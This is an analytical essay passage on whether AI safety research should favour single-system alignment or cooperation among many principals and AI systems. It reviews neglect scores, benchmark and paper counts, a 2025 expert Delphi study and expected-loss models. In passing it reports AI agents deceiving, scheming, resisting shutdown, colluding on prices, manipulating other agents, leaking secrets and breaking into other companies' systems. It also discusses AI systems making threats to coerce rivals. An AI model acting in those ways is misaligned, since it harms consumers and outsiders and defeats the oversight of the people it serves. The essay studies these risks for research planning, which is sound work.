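If AI can do cooperation research later, perhaps it can do alignment research later too, and then the argument for waiting favours neither. AI has already started doing some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

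Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, and trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five tests of the fault, and disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agent used the score to plan its next attempt and continued for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved performance on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

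The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods and gave them up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and on each of the seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the human idea. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers. Agents that began from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

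Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy results, so it exaggerates how good the winning method is. But the difference in cost is still large enough to matter. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour.

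Other studies support the same conclusion. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced similar faults with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) addresses the harder problem of how to align systems smarter than the people supervising them. In the experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers.

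In all these studies the researchers could measure success. Chen and colleagues chose their task partly for that reason, and cite an argument that automated research is dangerous where people must judge the results, because flawed judgement lets errors through. Their agents also needed several tests per fault, because the gains did not generalise when they had only one to improve on.

Cooperation research, like alignment research, has some parts that are easy to score and others that need judgement. An AI agent could try hundreds of training methods to raise the share of truces in a simulated dispute, such as Anthropic's software-rewriting experiment, because a program can count truces. No test set can establish that two governments will keep a bargain when either could gain by breaking it. In both fields, AI can do the easily scored work first, but the rest must wait until people trust the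 systems.

A laboratory that uses its own AI to improve alignment has to convince only itself that the results are sound, but every rival has to trust a method of cooperation. If one government's AI designs a treaty, the other government will be suspicious of it, however well aligned that AI is. The internet's engineers handled a mild form of this problem by publishing working code that anyone could test. It therefore makes more sense to leave a cooperation method to aligned AI if rivals can check it for themselves than if they must rely on the designer's good faith.

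Developers also cannot yet certify that a system is trustworthy. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult. A system with hidden aims could sabotage alignment or cooperation research, so research on detecting such aims has to come before either can be safely delegated. That research belongs to single/single alignment.

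### Which events come first

How much cooperation research can wait depends on the order in which three things arrive: AI systems that people can trust to do research, rival systems that can do catastrophic damage, and systems that are skilled at cooperating with each other.

| Order of events | What it implies for work done beforehand |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy research systems come years before dangerous rivalry | Alignment comes first, and most cooperation research can wait |
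| Trustworthy research systems and dangerous rivalry come together | The technical theory can wait, but tests of bargaining skill, limits on binding commitments and agreements between developers cannot |
| Dangerous rivalry comes before trustworthy research systems | Waiting fails, and people must do both kinds of research themselves |
| Systems learn to cooperate before they serve their principals well | Cooperation research could help them collude, so its release should wait for better alignment |

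The second order looks more likely, because the same model can do the research and be sold to customers. Anthropic, for example, sells access to Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the automated researchers. A developer's research system will probably not be far ahead of the products its customers use against each other, unless the developer holds it back.

In the third order, alignment would come too late, but Clifton and colleagues think some conflict research could still help. Developers might make broad changes to a system's training environments so that it does not acquire spite or a love of risk early on. The system might then be less inclined to start a war, even if it later turned out to be misaligned. They are tentative about this, and nobody has shown that the effects of such early changes would last through the rest of training.

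Critch and Krueger take the precautionary view that people can influence the outcome, and that pessimism is most useful when it prevents what it predicts. That is a good reason to do some multi/multi research early, but a handful of researchers might be enough. Early work also risks studying systems unlike the ones that eventually matter. To address this, Critch and Krueger propose repeatedly studying social dilemmas with whatever kind of AI is leading at the time. This would also show whether AI systems fail to cooperate in the ways people do, for which institutions already have some remedies, or in new ways.

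Developers could also try to bring about the first order. A laboratory with an aligned system could keep it off the market for a year and use it for cooperation research, so that the world got the benefits of that research before the risks of deployment. But the laboratory would give up a year's sales, and the delay would achieve little if a rival released a similar system in the meantime. The laboratories would have to agree to wait together before they had the AI system that was meant to help them cooperate.

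## Is research on many principals and many systems neglected?

Even if some cooperation research has to start early, adding people to it only helps if too few are already doing it. Critch judged a field's neglect by how much work he thought it needed, not by its size. He called work on accountability "highly neglected relative to where I'd like it to be" and mentioned separately that it was very small. The two measures can give different scores. Human-robot interaction, the study of how people and machines work together, was an established field in 2020, yet he scored its neglect at 4 out of 10 because he hoped all AI research would move towards it. He would have given it a 3 for readers who cared only about how small a field was.

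By this measure, a crowded field is neglected if its results fall short of what the problem requires. For example, Critch writes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that somebody has to work out how much competitive pressure an industry can tolerate, and what the people in it would need to see to accept a new arrangement as more cooperative than the old one. Counting papers on competition would not show whether any of them contains this work.

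### Who would pay for the work

Critch expected companies to do much of the work on alignment, because they cannot sell a system that ignores its customers. He thought robustness, the ability to cope with conditions unlike those in training, would never be neglected, since companies need it before they can launch a product. Advertisers had wanted research on people's preferences for years. He expected companies to take up interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, within a decade, as they found that it sped up their own development. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said he would send the next researcher to alignment instead if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want.

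The market gives companies little reason to prevent harm to people outside the sale. Ruth will pay for an assistant that finds her a flat, but she has little reason to pay extra for one that spares landlords and other tenants a flood of applications. Laws can make a company take outsiders into account, but Critch thought they do this best when one party is clearly responsible. He expected harms that several companies cause together to become pressing soon after each company had dealt with the harms it causes alone, because their products would then be legal to sell. He also worried, on technical grounds, that other agents make a system's surroundings more complicated, which leaves it less capacity to consider people who are not party to the deal.

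Political pressure, which Critch called *governance demand* to distinguish it from consumer demand, could lead companies to protect outsiders. His example was Twitter's decision to keep its policy on civic integrity, which he read as a response to its own employees and the public. Regulators rarely require something that looks impossible. If the method they need is ten years of research away, companies can say that nobody could comply, but that excuse is weaker if the method is a year away and weaker still if it exists. Critch therefore thought that the most useful thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety was to prepare methods for demands that would arise over the next 10 to 30 years. On this account, the work is neglected because the demand for it has not yet arisen.

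### The scores of November 2020

Critch scored ten existing research areas out of 10 and called the scores "entirely subjective". The neglect scores for 2030 are forecasts.

| Research area | Kind of delegation | Helps existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
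| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
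| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Accountability research looks for ways to hold people and institutions responsible for what their systems do. Critch rated it highly because technology companies were free to build dangerous systems in private. A drug company needs certification before making a synthetic virus, and must then follow standard safety procedures and admit outside auditors. In 2020 almost no comparable rules applied to a company building a powerful AI system.

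Computational social choice came next. Critch expected aligned systems to spread widely and make society too fast and complicated for people to monitor, so algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account. Somebody would then need to decide which principles those algorithms should obey. He thought leaving this question to future AI systems was a terrible idea, because people who had not studied it could not check whether the answers were reasonable.

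Critch's scores only partly favour work on many systems. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 for existential safety and forecast that its neglect score would fall to 0 by 2030. He gave preference learning, a core part of alignment, almost the same scores, 1 and 0. He recommended multi-agent learning mainly as a way to learn how hard it is to make groups of agents behave, and the only projects in it that he singled out for their potential were those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings.

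The neglect scores also differ little between research on one principal and research on several. In 2020, the three areas with several principals average 5 for neglect, and the four single/single areas average 4. For helpfulness, the averages are 7 and 4.75. Critch's preference therefore comes mostly from how much he thought the work would help, which is a judgement about the size of the risks. Agent foundations, the most neglected area in all three years, involves no particular principal. Critch estimated that one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, produced about half of the world's progress in it.

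The labels also understate Critch's interest in many principals. Interpretability, which ties for the highest helpfulness score, is labelled single/single, but Critch suspected that its most important use would be between institutions. Organisations that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to each other, and seeing into each other's systems might let them cooperate.

### The forecasts six years later

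Several of the fields that Critch expected to fill up are now busy. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed 3,555 papers that had appeared by July 2025, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and the rest from a collection of AI safety papers and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. All but 163 of the papers with an available text stayed within their own field's concerns. The shares reported for those 3,373 papers work out to 1,002 on fairness, 628 on transparency and interpretability, and 342 on reward modelling, which overlaps heavily with preference learning. A paper can appear under more than one heading.

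Interest in groups of agents has grown too. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found 40 benchmarks (standard tests) of how safely AI agents behave. Nine are mainly about risks from several agents, the most for any of the ten kinds of risk. One dates from 2024, six from 2025 and two from the first months of 2026. These benchmarks use language models and don't exactly match the field Critch scored, but the trend is in the direction he forecast.

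These totals measure how much researchers produce, while Critch's scores measure how far the results fall short of what is needed. A thousand papers on fairness could fail to address his concern, since he complained in 2020 that most fairness research had little to do with the safety of society as a whole. The forecasts for accountability and social choice are harder to check, even for the amount of research, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give no total for either area to compare with 2020. They do describe a substantial body of work on auditing AI systems, mostly from the ethics side, that would count towards accountability. They also found that safety and ethics research meet most directly in value alignment, where some papers dispute whether conflicting values can be combined into a single target, which is a question for social choice.

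### Whether alignment pays either

Critch's commercial argument has a weakness, because customers pay for obedience they can see. Ruth can check whether her assistant found a flat within her budget, but not whether the model behind it would still obey if it had the power to refuse, and her subscription will not depend on the answer. The misleading output that Redwood Research reported came on very hard tasks, where users are least able to notice it. If a system did escape control, most of the loss would fall on people who had never bought it. Failure at the hardest part of alignment would therefore harm outsiders too, and no customer is paying to prevent that.

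The benchmarks support this objection. Of the 40 Li and colleagues catalogued, 17 test whether an agent gives in to harmful users or to malicious content in its surroundings, and only six test an agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. Only one of those six had passed peer review by early 2026. So the part of alignment that matters most for preventing catastrophe has fewer benchmarks than multi-agent risk. Critch would probably reply that a company still has more reason to control its own system than to prevent a harm it shares with its rivals.

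Some invented figures show how much difference that makes. Suppose one company's faulty system would cause a loss of 100, and fixing it costs 10. If the company would bear 20 per cent of the loss, it spends 10 to save 20. Now suppose ten companies each cause a tenth of the same loss and could each prevent their part for 1. If they would bear 20 per cent of the total between them, each would bear 2 per cent. A company that prevents its part reduces the total loss by 10 but saves itself only 0.2, so it does not spend the 1. None of the ten acts, even though spending 10 between them would save them 20.

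The single company's incentive also disappears if it would bear only 5 per cent of the loss, because it would be spending 10 to save 5. In a catastrophe that kills everyone, the company would lose everything it has, but that is a small part of the total loss, and the company may doubt that the danger is real. Critch's argument therefore gives a reason to expect more neglect where several companies share the blame, but it doesn't show that companies will solve alignment on their own.

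Companies have a commercial reason to pay for some multi/multi work. Two firms whose agents negotiate with each other will want agents that keep their promises, and Kosoy expected companies to adopt cooperative systems for this reason. But there is no buyer for work that protects people outside the deal, such as the customers who paid more when the agents in Anthropic's simulated market matched prices. Critch's commercial argument best supports this protective work, however many systems are involved.

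### Research under other names

Another objection is that much of this work already exists in fields that safety researchers seldom count. Game theory studies rivals' choices, and mechanism design studies rules under which self-interested parties produce a good outcome. Multi-agent learning and AI governance are also active fields. Critch himself described preventing harmful agent-agnostic processes as a mechanism design problem. He also credited earlier work, including a 2016 model of companies that drop safety standards to win a race, Charles Perrow's 1984 book on accidents in tightly linked systems, and research on "structural risk" by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe.

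If all of this counts, the field is large, but it could still supply little of what is needed. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that criminologists have mostly treated AI as a tool, either for their own research or for criminals, and have yet to study what happens when AI agents interact. He asks whether theories of human crime would explain unlawful behaviour that arises between machines. He also notes that AI papers can be out of date after five years, while criminologists may still call a ten-year-old paper recent, so criminology could respond too slowly to help.

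Game theory applies more easily to AI systems than criminology does, because its models never depended on human players. The game of the two rival firms works the same way whether people or programs make the choices. But researchers need experiments on current models to learn facts about the players, such as whether a language model will honour a truce or interpret a rival's price list as an invitation to collude. The remaining gap is therefore narrower than all of multi/multi research, but having plenty of economists does not close it.

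Some of the relevant work is not AI research, so a count of research papers would miss it. Christiano expected that the institutional improvements he wanted would mostly not look like AI research, and he did not think computer scientists were the best people to make them. Governments have begun to take an interest. *Risks and Controls for Multi‑Agent Systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, offers a framework for deploying AI agents across organisational boundaries, a commercial example of the multi/multi case.

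### Six papers and nine benchmarks

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's figures support Critch's view less than they seem to. They found just six papers on whether systems that are safe individually are also safe collectively, a theme that includes collusion, correlated failures and failures of coordination between AI systems. It was the rarest of their 15 themes. But the six are 4 per cent of the 163 papers that engaged seriously with both AI safety and AI ethics or brought the concerns of the two together, not a share of all 3,555 papers. That group would exclude a safety paper on colluding agents that ignored the ethics literature, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list collusion between agents as a concern found almost only in safety papers.

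The way they found the six also calls for caution. The researchers used a language model to assign 94 codes to the contents of the 163 papers and group the codes into themes, and they did not check the themes against an independent reading. They did compare the model's earlier scores, which had been used to select the 163 papers, with their own. Agreement was only moderate until they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements.

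Of the 163 papers, 23 or 24 discuss how races between developers turn safety into a collective-action problem. They make up between 13.6 and 15.6 per cent of each of the three groups in the total. These papers concern many principals, even if the AI systems themselves never interact. If the field is defined by principals, it includes them and has about four times as many papers as it does when defined by interacting systems.

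The benchmarks have the opposite problem, because the label "multi-agent" covers too much. Four of the nine that Li and colleagues class as multi-agent test how well a team withstands a bad agent or an attack. PsySafe, for example, gives some agents a "dark" personality and measures whether the others follow. BAD-ACTS plants an agent that tries to manipulate its colleagues into harmful actions, and it succeeded between 3 and 53 per cent of the time, depending on the model. SafeAgents compares ways of organising a team. On one set of coding tasks, attacks succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time against a single agent and 83.7 per cent against a team under a central coordinator. These findings matter for single/multi delegation, but they have little to do with rival owners. Another three benchmarks look at private data leaking between agents, agents committing fraud together, and secret coalitions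 inside a team.

Going by Li and colleagues' descriptions, only two of the nine benchmarks clearly resemble a meeting between parties with separate interests. ColludeBench tests for secret cooperation between agents acting as competing sellers and bidders. In its tests, such cooperation reduced consumers' gains from 79.3 to zero. In MAGPIE, agents must work together while keeping sensitive information to themselves. Even when explicitly told not to share it, Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed up to half of it and GPT-5 up to 35 per cent. Neither benchmark tests whether rivals' agents can reach an agreement that protects outsiders and then keep it.

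All nine benchmarks run in closed test environments with a limited set of tools, and six measure only safety, so an agent could score well on those six by doing nothing useful. Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four benchmarks of other kinds and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Having many benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that researchers can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. By Critch's definition, either multi-agent safety or alignment could have the most benchmarks and still be neglected.

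### A ratio of effort

The ratio of work on aligning single systems to work on many principals or many systems depends almost entirely on what one counts. The alignment benchmarks counted here are the four in the table on misaligned goals and the six on agents' own tendencies. The alignment papers are those on reward modelling in two of the three groups that make up the 163 papers.

| What is counted | Single-system alignment | Many agents or principals | Ratio |
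|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, by label | 10 | 9 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Benchmarks, only those with separate interests | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 |
| Papers engaging with both fields, collective safety only | At least 27 | 6 | At least 4.5 to 1 |
| The same papers, with races between developers added | At least 27 | 23 to 30 | Roughly 1 to 1 |

The paper counts are not directly comparable, because an author assigned the reward-modelling label from titles and abstracts, while the model assigned the themes from full texts. Reward modelling is also only one part of alignment, so the count of 27 leaves out most work on deception or control.

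None of these rows measures effort. A benchmark might take two students a summer or a laboratory a year, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left funding out of their analysis. Companies also train their commercial models to follow instructions, and much of that work is never published, so the ratio in staff and money probably favours alignment more than the ratio in publications does. How much more depends on whether ordinary product training counts as alignment research. Critch would say it largely does, and many alignment researchers would disagree. The published counts range from about 1:1 to 5:1, but they can't be used to estimate the ratio of effort.

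## Which failure accounts for more of the expected loss?

Putting several times as much effort into alignment as into work on many principals could be right if alignment failures threatened far more damage. Finding out would require estimates of the expected loss from each kind of failure, but most of the probabilities researchers have published are for other questions.

The right way to divide the expected loss would be to apply both the alignment test and the coordination test to every possible catastrophe. This would give four parts, one for each combination of results.

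| Part of the expected loss | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| $L_A$ | Only perfect alignment |
| $L_C$ | Only an agreement |
| $L_E$ | Either one alone |
| $L_B$ | Only both together |

Perfect alignment alone would prevent $L_A + L_E$, and an agreement alone would prevent $L_C + L_E$, so the difference is $L_A - L_C$. Their Shapley shares differ by the same amount, because averaging over the order in which the remedies are applied splits $L_E$ and $L_B$ equally. Catastrophes that either remedy would have prevented, like the losses from the brokers' hastily released trading agent, may be the most common kind, but they do not affect which failure accounts for more of the expected loss.

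Forecasters rarely estimate these four parts. They sort catastrophes by scenario, for example by whether one party or several lost control, and a single scenario can contain all four parts. Their time horizons range from five years to a century, and their thresholds for catastrophe from a million deaths to human extinction.

### Critch's 10 per cent and Shulman's reply

In the 2021 discussion of the Production Web, Critch put the chance of extinction this century through rival cultures giving up control at 10 per cent or more, and the chance that a single party takes over the world at about 3 per cent at most. He stated both figures as bets he would make. Both were well below what he would have said three years earlier, a drop he credited to computer scientists becoming more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments beginning to press the industry.

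Critch was counting the parties involved, not the remedies that would have worked, so his ratio of more than three to one doesn't establish that coordination is the larger problem. He had conceded that good enough alignment would prevent the Production Web, so alignment would remove at least some of his 10 per cent. His 3 per cent may also include takeovers by a small group whose systems obey it perfectly, which would not be alignment failures.

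Shulman agreed in his reply that a disaster might well involve software from more than one company or country. Competition could lead one party to release a rogue system that beats its rivals because nobody put resources into aligning it, or a flaw in a leading company's software could spread. In either case, he thought, systems that try to help their users and do not lie to them or kill them would remove "a supermajority of the risk", though he gave no numerical estimate.

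These invented figures show how both men could be right. Suppose alignment alone would prevent 8 of Critch's 10 points of risk, an agreement alone would prevent 9, and no disaster takes both to prevent. Then either one alone would prevent the same 7 points. Suppose also that only alignment would prevent a takeover by one party.

| Scenario | Only alignment | Only an agreement | Either | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
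| Several parties lose control | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| One party takes over | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Both scenarios | 4 | 2 | 7 | 13 |

Alignment failure accounts for more of the expected loss, because alignment would prevent 11 of the 13 points and an agreement would prevent 9. This holds even though the scenario with several parties is over three times as likely. The order reverses if half of the takeover risk comes from groups whose AI systems obey them, because only an agreement could have stopped those groups. The loss that only alignment would prevent then falls to 2.5 points, and the loss that only an agreement would prevent rises to 3.5. Since so small a change reverses the order, neither man's figures settle the question.

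Critch once made the comparison directly, saying that if humanity is on track to survive, the reason will mostly be technical progress on bargaining, cooperation and governance. He offered the Shapley value as a way to define "mostly" but gave no figure for the share. Christiano thought competition too weak to matter unless alignment turns out to be hard, and that view would make $L_C$ tiny. He added that Critch might assign more of the total risk to causes nobody has thought of yet. Those risks don't belong to any of the four parts until someone can say what would prevent them.

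### The Delphi study of 2025

The most detailed recent estimates come from a Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

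The researchers divided AI risks into 24 kinds, and each expert rated the severity of those they knew about. For each risk, the expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning sensible, cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the risks most relevant here. The business-as-usual figure for misalignment, 17 per cent, is the sum of the reported 9 per cent under pragmatic mitigations and the reported fall of 8 points.

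| Risk | Experts in the area | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for competitive dynamics runs from 12.0 to 21.6 per cent, so the panel's averages don't show whether it or misalignment is more probable. A further category, "multi-agent risks", was rated by 109 experts. With mitigations, the panel put all 24 risks above 5 per cent and only five above 10. Multi-agent risks was not one of those five, so its probability lies between 5 and 10 per cent.

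Under the definitions the experts used, we cannot treat misalignment as the single/single problem, with competitive dynamics and multi-agent risks as the multi/multi problem.

- *Competitive dynamics* means a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems". The loss comes from a bad system, which better alignment might have prevented, and the race makes the release more likely. Much of this category probably belongs to $L_E$.
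- *Misalignment* means acting against ethical standards or human goals, "especially the goals of designers or users". One panellist counted a model that is aligned to its user but not to society. On that reading, an agent that fixes prices exactly as its seller wishes is misaligned, although it serves its principal well.
- *Multi-agent risks* include conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses, whoever owns the agents. The attack on Hugging Face would count, although it was an alignment failure with one principal.

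Panellists' comments make the categories even harder to separate. One included the multi-agent category among their top three concerns but described it as "ineffective alignment of AI with human values and goals". Another expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the danger from misaligned systems, mainly by slowing AI progress and forcing laboratories to adopt basic security. If many experts reasoned this way, much of the 8-point fall reflects what governments could do more than what alignment research could do.

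### Risks that make other risks worse

One anonymous panellist described multi-agent risks as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in themselves. Groups of agents might invent private languages or coordinate cyberattacks, but on this view people would want the remedies anyway, which are tools for seeing inside systems and controls on deploying them. An expert with this view would count deaths from a coordinated cyberattack under cyberattacks and give the multi-agent category a low probability.

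Other panellists saw the groups themselves as the danger. One worried less about the first system as versatile as a person suddenly seizing control than about many such systems dividing up work and acting together faster than people could intervene. Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. These experts might count the same cyberattack under multi-agent risks. The category's average therefore combines estimates from experts with different views of what it includes.

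Double counting can also occur with causes further back. One panellist put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40 per cent under business as usual, reasoning that it directly causes other harms, including races and hasty releases. A disaster that began with weak regulation, led to a race and ended with a misaligned system could be counted in full under governance failure, races and misalignment.

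The categories' probabilities therefore can't be added. Under business as usual, the panel gave at least 18 of the 24 risks a 10 per cent chance or more of catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or 85 per cent. If they all described the same few disasters, the chance could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the figure for the highest single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for the joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

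### Why the panel's numbers are not forecasts

Saeri and colleagues call their figures summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They chose specialists, who can tell 24 technical risks apart, over forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Specialists in a risk may worry about it more than other people do, and those who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than those who don't. Research on long-range forecasting has found that experts often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes in their field than the best general forecasters do.

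Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, though for much worse events. Saeri and colleagues cite probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030 for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, and roughly 3 per cent for human extinction from AI this century. The panel's lower threshold raises the probability, so the gap does not prove that the panel was wrong. Saeri and colleagues report that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, but that margin is too wide to help much in comparing 7 per cent with 9 per cent.

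The study's description of pragmatic mitigations was deliberately brief, so experts may have imagined different policies. A large fall in risk could mean that they thought the problem was easy to reduce, or only that the risk started high. The five-year horizon also leaves out most of the period in Critch's estimate, and the researchers acknowledge that security disasters may be easier to picture on their scale than gradual social change. Both features could lead the study to understate the slow loss of control that he feared. But the panel finished eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, which might have raised some experts' estimates for misaligned agents.

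A high rating for a field of research doesn't show that the problem it studies accounts for more of the expected loss. *Expert Survey* (2025) consistently ranked work on interactions between many agents among the more promising areas of research on AI reliability and security. But it ranked areas by importance multiplied by tractability, so a moderately important problem that is easy to work on could outrank a more important one that is harder.

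### Outcomes worse than extinction

Expected loss also depends on the size of the harm, which the panel's scale mostly hides. Its top level begins at 1 million deaths and includes the end of humanity. Suppose one risk has a 16 per cent chance of killing 1 million people, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion. The first is 160 times more likely to reach the top level, but the second accounts for 50 times as many expected deaths. Saeri and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem, noting that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

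Some outcomes could be worse than extinction, such as a war in which one side deliberately makes vast numbers of people suffer for generations. If conflict between AI systems could cause that, coordination failure might account for most of the expected loss even if such a war were very unlikely.

The argument begins with threats. Suppose a system serving a ruthless government demands territory from a rival and commits itself to a punishment if the rival refuses. It gains $g$ if the rival gives in, which happens with probability $c$, and pays a cost $k$ to carry out the punishment if the rival does not. The threat pays when

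$$c\,g > (1-c)\,k.$$

If $g$ is 10 and $k$ is 2, the threat is worth making whenever $c$ is above one in six. This holds when $c$ is 20 per cent, even though the system will then have to carry out the threat four times out of five. The victims' suffering does not appear in the inequality, so nothing in the calculation limits it. The threatening system also has a reason to aim at whatever its target values most. If the target faithfully serves people who care about human welfare, the most effective threat is against human welfare. Better alignment could then make this danger worse, since nobody can blackmail a system with the suffering of people it does not care about.

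The argument has several weak points. If the threatening system knows that its target will never give in, $c$ is zero and the threat only costs money. This protects the target only if the threatening system learns of the refusal before it commits itself. Even after a rival has refused, both sides would usually prefer a settlement. A system that accepted 3 units of territory instead of 10 would still do better than one that spent 2 to punish. The threat would therefore be carried out only if skilled negotiators failed in one of the ways Clifton and colleagues described, such as binding themselves too early, and the chance of that is unknown.

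Alignment failures could also lead to outcomes worse than extinction. A system that developed a preference for harming others during training would be badly misaligned with almost any principal, and it could do harm without a rival. Suffering counts towards $L_C$ only if well-aligned systems would still cause it through their conflicts.

How much worse these outcomes are than extinction depends on a moral judgement about whether to count the loss of future generations. Someone who counts only the people alive at the time might regard generations of torture as hundreds or thousands of times worse than 8 billion deaths. The ratio is smaller if every lost future generation counts too, because extinction is then far worse.

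The probability is even harder to pin down. Take extinction as a loss of 1, and suppose that $L_A$ is 0.10 and $L_C$ from extinction alone is 0.01. Let conflict between well-aligned systems also have a probability $q$ of causing an outcome $M$ times as bad as extinction. Coordination failure then accounts for more if

$$0.01 + qM > 0.10.$$

If $q$ is one in ten thousand, $M$ must exceed 900. If $q$ is one in a million, $M$ must exceed 90,000. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two values, so the answer depends on a guess about $q$.

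This kind of reasoning can also favour almost any large enough disaster. One of the panellists thought the welfare of AI systems was almost certainly not a risk, but allowed a one in a million chance that AI systems could suffer, in which case people might instantly cause suffering "many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming". By that estimate, the welfare of AI systems might outweigh both alignment and coordination. The possibility of extreme suffering is a good reason not to measure loss by the probability of extinction alone, but it is weak evidence that coordination failure accounts for more of the expected loss.

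### When each failure accounts for more

A simple model shows what the comparison depends on. Let $m$ be the probability that misaligned systems cause a catastrophe, and $s$ the share of those catastrophes that no agreement between rivals would have prevented. Let $d$ be the probability that rivals whose systems serve them perfectly would still cause one because they had no agreement. Suppose that the two dangers are independent and that every catastrophe causes a loss of 1.

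Alignment is the only remedy when a misaligned system that no agreement would have stopped causes a catastrophe and the rivals would otherwise have been safe. That has probability $ms(1-d)$. An agreement is the only remedy when the rivalry would have been fatal anyway and there is no such misaligned system, which has probability $d(1-ms)$. The gap is

$$L_A - L_C = ms(1-d) - d(1-ms) = ms - d.$$

Alignment failure accounts for more if $ms$ is greater than $d$, and coordination failure accounts for more if it is smaller.

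| Probability of catastrophe from misaligned systems ($m$) | Share that no agreement would stop ($s$) | Coordination accounts for more if $d$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% |

Critch's 10 per cent includes disasters in which competition made the systems worse and better alignment would have saved everyone, so it is not an estimate of $d$. His view that coordination failure accounts for more of the expected loss requires that $d$ is large, that $m$ is small because companies fix alignment for their own reasons, or that $s$ is small because most misaligned systems come out of races that an agreement could have stopped. He has argued for all three, most firmly for the second.

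Shulman's view implies a small $d$ for ordinary companies, since well-advised governments would step in, but allows a larger $d$ for great powers that knowingly gamble. $s$ is high if a catastrophe could begin in a laboratory with no serious rival, or if developers would miss the fault however long they tested.

The evidence for $m$ is more direct than the evidence for $d$. Developers have found agents breaking into other companies' systems and admit that their audits missed some of the worst behaviour, but no experiment has yet tested well-aligned agents working for real rivals against each other. This suggests, but only weakly, that alignment failure is the larger source of expected loss at present, because a lack of experiments is not evidence that $d$ is small.

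As in the game of the two rival firms, progress on alignment could reverse the order. Suppose $m$ is 20 per cent, $s$ is one half and $d$ is 3 per cent, so $ms$ is 10 per cent and exceeds $d$. If better alignment cut $m$ to 4 per cent, $ms$ would fall to 2 per cent, and coordination failure would account for more of the expected loss.

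## How to divide a research portfolio between the two

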